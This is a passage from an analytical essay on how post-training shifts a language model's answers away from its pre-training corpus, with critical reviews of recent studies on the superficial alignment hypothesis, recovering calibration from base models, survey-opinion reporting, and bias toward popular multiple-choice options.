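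| Reference model's odds against the rarer answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 52.1% | 50.2% |
| 99 to 1 | 61.3% | 51.1% |
| 999 to 1 | 66.6% | 51.7% |
| 999,999 to 1 | 79.9% | 53.4% |

When raters clearly prefer one answer, it is nearly right to say that they replace the corpus in deciding what the model answers. The corpus decides only when raters are almost exactly indifferent. Even a 52 to 48 split multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 2.2 at β = 0.1 and by about 3,000 at β = 0.01.

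Raters and reward models probably have the least preference between two answers that differ only in a detail they can't judge, such as the date of an obscure church bell. An assistant gets many questions about such details, and few of them resemble the questions whose answers raters compared.

Even when raters overturn the corpus's majority answer, the answer they prefer still comes from the corpus. Raters who prefer "no" when asked whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker are promoting the view of the minority of writers who had it right. The corpus also supplies skills that post-training barely covers. InstructGPT's post-training examples and comparisons were almost entirely in English, yet when OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote one in French. GPT-3, which had not had this post-training, had replied with more story prompts. Post-training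 taught InstructGPT to do what the user asks, using French it had already learned from the corpus.

### Compute and exam scores

Post-training used to take little computing compared with pre-training. OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the largest InstructGPT model and 60 for reinforcement learning, together about 1.8% of the 3,640 that pre-training GPT-3 had taken. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.) The share has since grown, but it doesn't measure how much post-training influences a model's answers. A system prompt involves no training at all, yet a few sentences in Grok's shifted many of its political answers.

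Exam scores are better evidence. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4's base model and the version trained with RLHF did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI gave them. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability to pass exams came mainly from pre-training.

Two models with the same average score can still give different answers. If each gets 75% right, they could differ on as many as half of the questions, with each getting right everything the other gets wrong. Exams also rarely include questions on which raters and authors disagree. TruthfulQA consists of such questions, and GPT-4's score there did improve with RLHF.

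### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues generalized the idea that post-training adds little into the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with people. They had trained a base model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples, and called the result LIMA. Other researchers later adapted base models by training small add-ons with less than 1% as many parameters as the model, or by writing a careful prompt without changing the weights. Critics replied that if the knowledge were already there, performance should level off after very little training, but on many tasks it keeps improving.

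Part of the trouble is that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance when it can use the model for free:

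$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built programs containing compressed training examples, add-on weights or a compressed prompt, and counted their bits. Each program's length is an upper limit on the task's true complexity.

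They tested three open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks, which supports the hypothesis. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pre-trained typically took megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, programs shorter by several orders of magnitude reached the same performance. By this measure, post-training had added a good deal of information about the tasks to the weights, even if pre-training had made the performance possible.

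A "superficial" change can still affect a great many answers. A file of 151 kilobytes holds 1.2 million bits, enough in principle to set the answers to 1.2 million yes-or-no questions from a list fixed in advance. An addition that is tiny next to what a model has learned about arithmetic or French could therefore reverse its answers on every known controversy. The hypothesis is mainly about skills, and it can be true of them even if the few people who direct post-training decide most of the disputed answers.

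### Getting the base model's confidence back

Post-training usually makes a model overconfident. If it destroyed the information behind the base model's better-calibrated confidence, no method should be able to recover that confidence from the finished model. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to recover it, neither of which uses correct answers.

The simpler method uses the base model to estimate confidence in the post-trained model's answers. The base model processes the question and the post-trained model's answer, and the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens is used as the confidence. Across five sets of questions and three models, this cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 37.0 to 16.4 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the ECE fell from 17.3 to 3.1.

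The other method avoids running the full base model when a user asks a question. Before a network produces its probabilities, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the final hidden state. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the post-trained model's hidden states to the base model's, then passed the result through the base model's output layer. The average ECE was 18.6 points, nearly as good as the first method's. With Llama 3.1 8B, a map trained on one set of questions worked about as well on the others. Ordinary temperature scaling, which, unlike the map, uses correct answers, got almost 9 points worse when fitted on one set and applied to the others.

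The linear map is the more telling result. Once trained, its only input for a new question is the post-trained model's hidden state, so that state must still contain the information that lets the map give one answer 50% and another 90%. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely lose the calibration information, which seems right for trivia. But the recovery is far from complete on harder material. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the ECE was still between 21 and 32 points even when the base model did the marking.

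Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, also use the base model as the standard, but they reduce the correction to a single temperature. They choose it so that the post-trained model matches the base model in both its final probabilities and how steadily its preference for an answer builds up through the network's layers. The second criterion gets more weight on questions where the two models' processing diverges more sharply. On MMLU, this reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8 to 2.9 points and that of Gemma 3 27B from 23.8 to 5.2. A temperature chosen using the correct answers reduced Llama's ECE slightly further, to 1.5, and gave the same 5.2 for Gemma.

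Users of a closed assistant can't apply either method. Both need the base model or its output layer, at least to set up the correction, and companies rarely release those for their leading models.

### What a model answers and what it can report

Opinions may survive in a similar way. A post-trained model that always answers "yes" when asked whether to close the main street may still be able to report that a quarter of residents oppose it.

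*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared two ways of asking post-trained models questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers told the models to reply as a typical respondent from one of 66 countries and regions. In one version, the model picked an option, and the researchers recorded its probabilities for all of them. In the other, the model wrote what percentage of people would choose each option. Averaged over three models, the two versions had different top answers on 37% of the questions.

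The stated percentages were closer to the real survey results, with match scores of 0.84 to 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the answer probabilities. Almost all of the advantage came from better matching how spread out people's answers were. On a scale where 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means an even spread, people's answers averaged 0.77, the models' answer probabilities 0.17 to 0.51, and the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87. The two versions were about equally good at predicting the most popular option.

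The stated percentages were thus too even, which inflates their match with any population that is evenly divided. When one of the models, OLMo 3.1 32B, stated percentages without being told whom to imitate, Mongolia was the second-closest match among the 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolians happened to be divided on many of the questions. Some of the models' apparent knowledge of public opinion may be a tendency to spread percentages evenly across the answers.

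Liu and colleagues also mixed the stated percentages with the answer probabilities, giving the probabilities just enough weight that the mixture usually kept the model's real top answer. Across six models and three surveys, the mixture had the same top answer as the model on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages. However, its total variation distance from people's answers was somewhat larger, at 0.34 instead of 0.29. The mixture describes the model more accurately but contains no new information about people.

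The study included no base models, so it can't show that the stated percentages come from the corpus. The corpus is still the most likely source, since raters rarely have reason to teach a model how Mongolians answer surveys.

### Famous names in multiple-choice tests

If the corpus still governs a finished model's answers, we might expect the model to favor whatever appears often in it. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, using 12,210 multiple-choice questions and 22 open models, some base and some post-trained. They measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. One model, for example, chose the famous Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici.

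The headline result comes from a condition in which all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. According to the paper, models in this condition chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time, but every wrong answer there is a popular one. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has that 66% on one of the four question sets, got 31.1% of these questions right and 68.9% wrong, so its 66% is little more than its error rate. The paper also emphasizes a strong negative correlation between being right and choosing a popular option, but this is largely built in too, since a model that guessed blindly would also show one.

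The contrast with other wrong options for the same questions can reveal a bias. The table gives accuracy in three conditions. The average covers all four question sets, but the two larger commercial models answered only one of them, which has 874 questions.

| Wrong options | Average of 22 open models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
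| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 67.3% | 64.6% |

The popularity of the wrong options made almost no difference to the open models' accuracy. Abdallah and colleagues found that when they replaced popular wrong options with unpopular ones, the models correctly answered 29% of the questions they had missed. They take this as proof that the models knew the answers and popularity misled them. But the models also corrected about 27% of their mistakes when the replacements were random, so most of these reversals may only show that models change their answers when the alternatives change.

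These averages could still hide a real bias. The researchers note that very famous wrong options can be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. This would offset any attraction they have. The condition with unpopular options is also diluted, because most right answers were obscure and the researchers used the random options wherever there weren't enough candidates less popular than the right answer.

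The commercial models are better evidence of a bias. Both are post-trained, and both lost 6 to 7 points when the wrong options were famous. A bias toward famous options apparently remains after post-training, though the comparison doesn't show whether post-training weakened or strengthened it.

Measuring how much of the corpus survives post-training requires comparing base models with their post-trained versions, and the study has only one such pair, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. Their popularity correlations are identical, but this means little given how the test produces them. In a more informative check, the researchers correlated each name's popularity with the probability a model gives to the name by itself, outside any question. The rank correlation was 0.73 for Mistral and 0.72 for Zephyr, so post-training seems to have barely changed which names are familiar to the model.

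The paper's remedy, lowering the probability of popular options, raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% when all the wrong options were popular. In that condition, someone who knew nothing and always chose the least famous name would score 100%. When the wrong options were unpopular, the remedy raised average accuracy by 2.5 points.

### Where post-training overrides the corpus

There is also evidence that post-training changes more than a model's manner. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the shallow part of what an aligned model has learned and adds only that part to the base model. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the resulting model still fell short of the fully aligned one on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is suggestive because a change in which beliefs prevail in the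 model's answers would be expected to show up there. However, some of the gap between the two models may come from imperfect extraction.

Luo and colleagues looked for where in the models the override happens by measuring, at each layer, which MMLU answer option each model favoured. When Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version gave the same answer, their processing was nearly the same throughout, and post-training had mainly raised the final confidence. When they gave different answers, their processing was similar through the early layers and then diverged sharply at an intermediate one. Models that give different answers must diverge somewhere, but if post-training had only filtered the output, we would expect them to diverge only at the end.

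This also limits what a base model can restore, because its confidence is a poor guide to an answer it would not have given. Matching just the final probabilities on all questions reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B only from 10.8 to 10.3 points. An earlier method that used only the questions on which the base and post-trained models agreed reduced it to 7.8.

For example, suppose post-training has taught a model to answer "no" to the shaving question, while its base model still answers "yes" 60% of the time. If the base model scores the answer "no", it will give it a confidence of 40%. Such scores may be well calibrated over thousands of trivia questions, but this score would be too low, because the base model repeats a common mistake.
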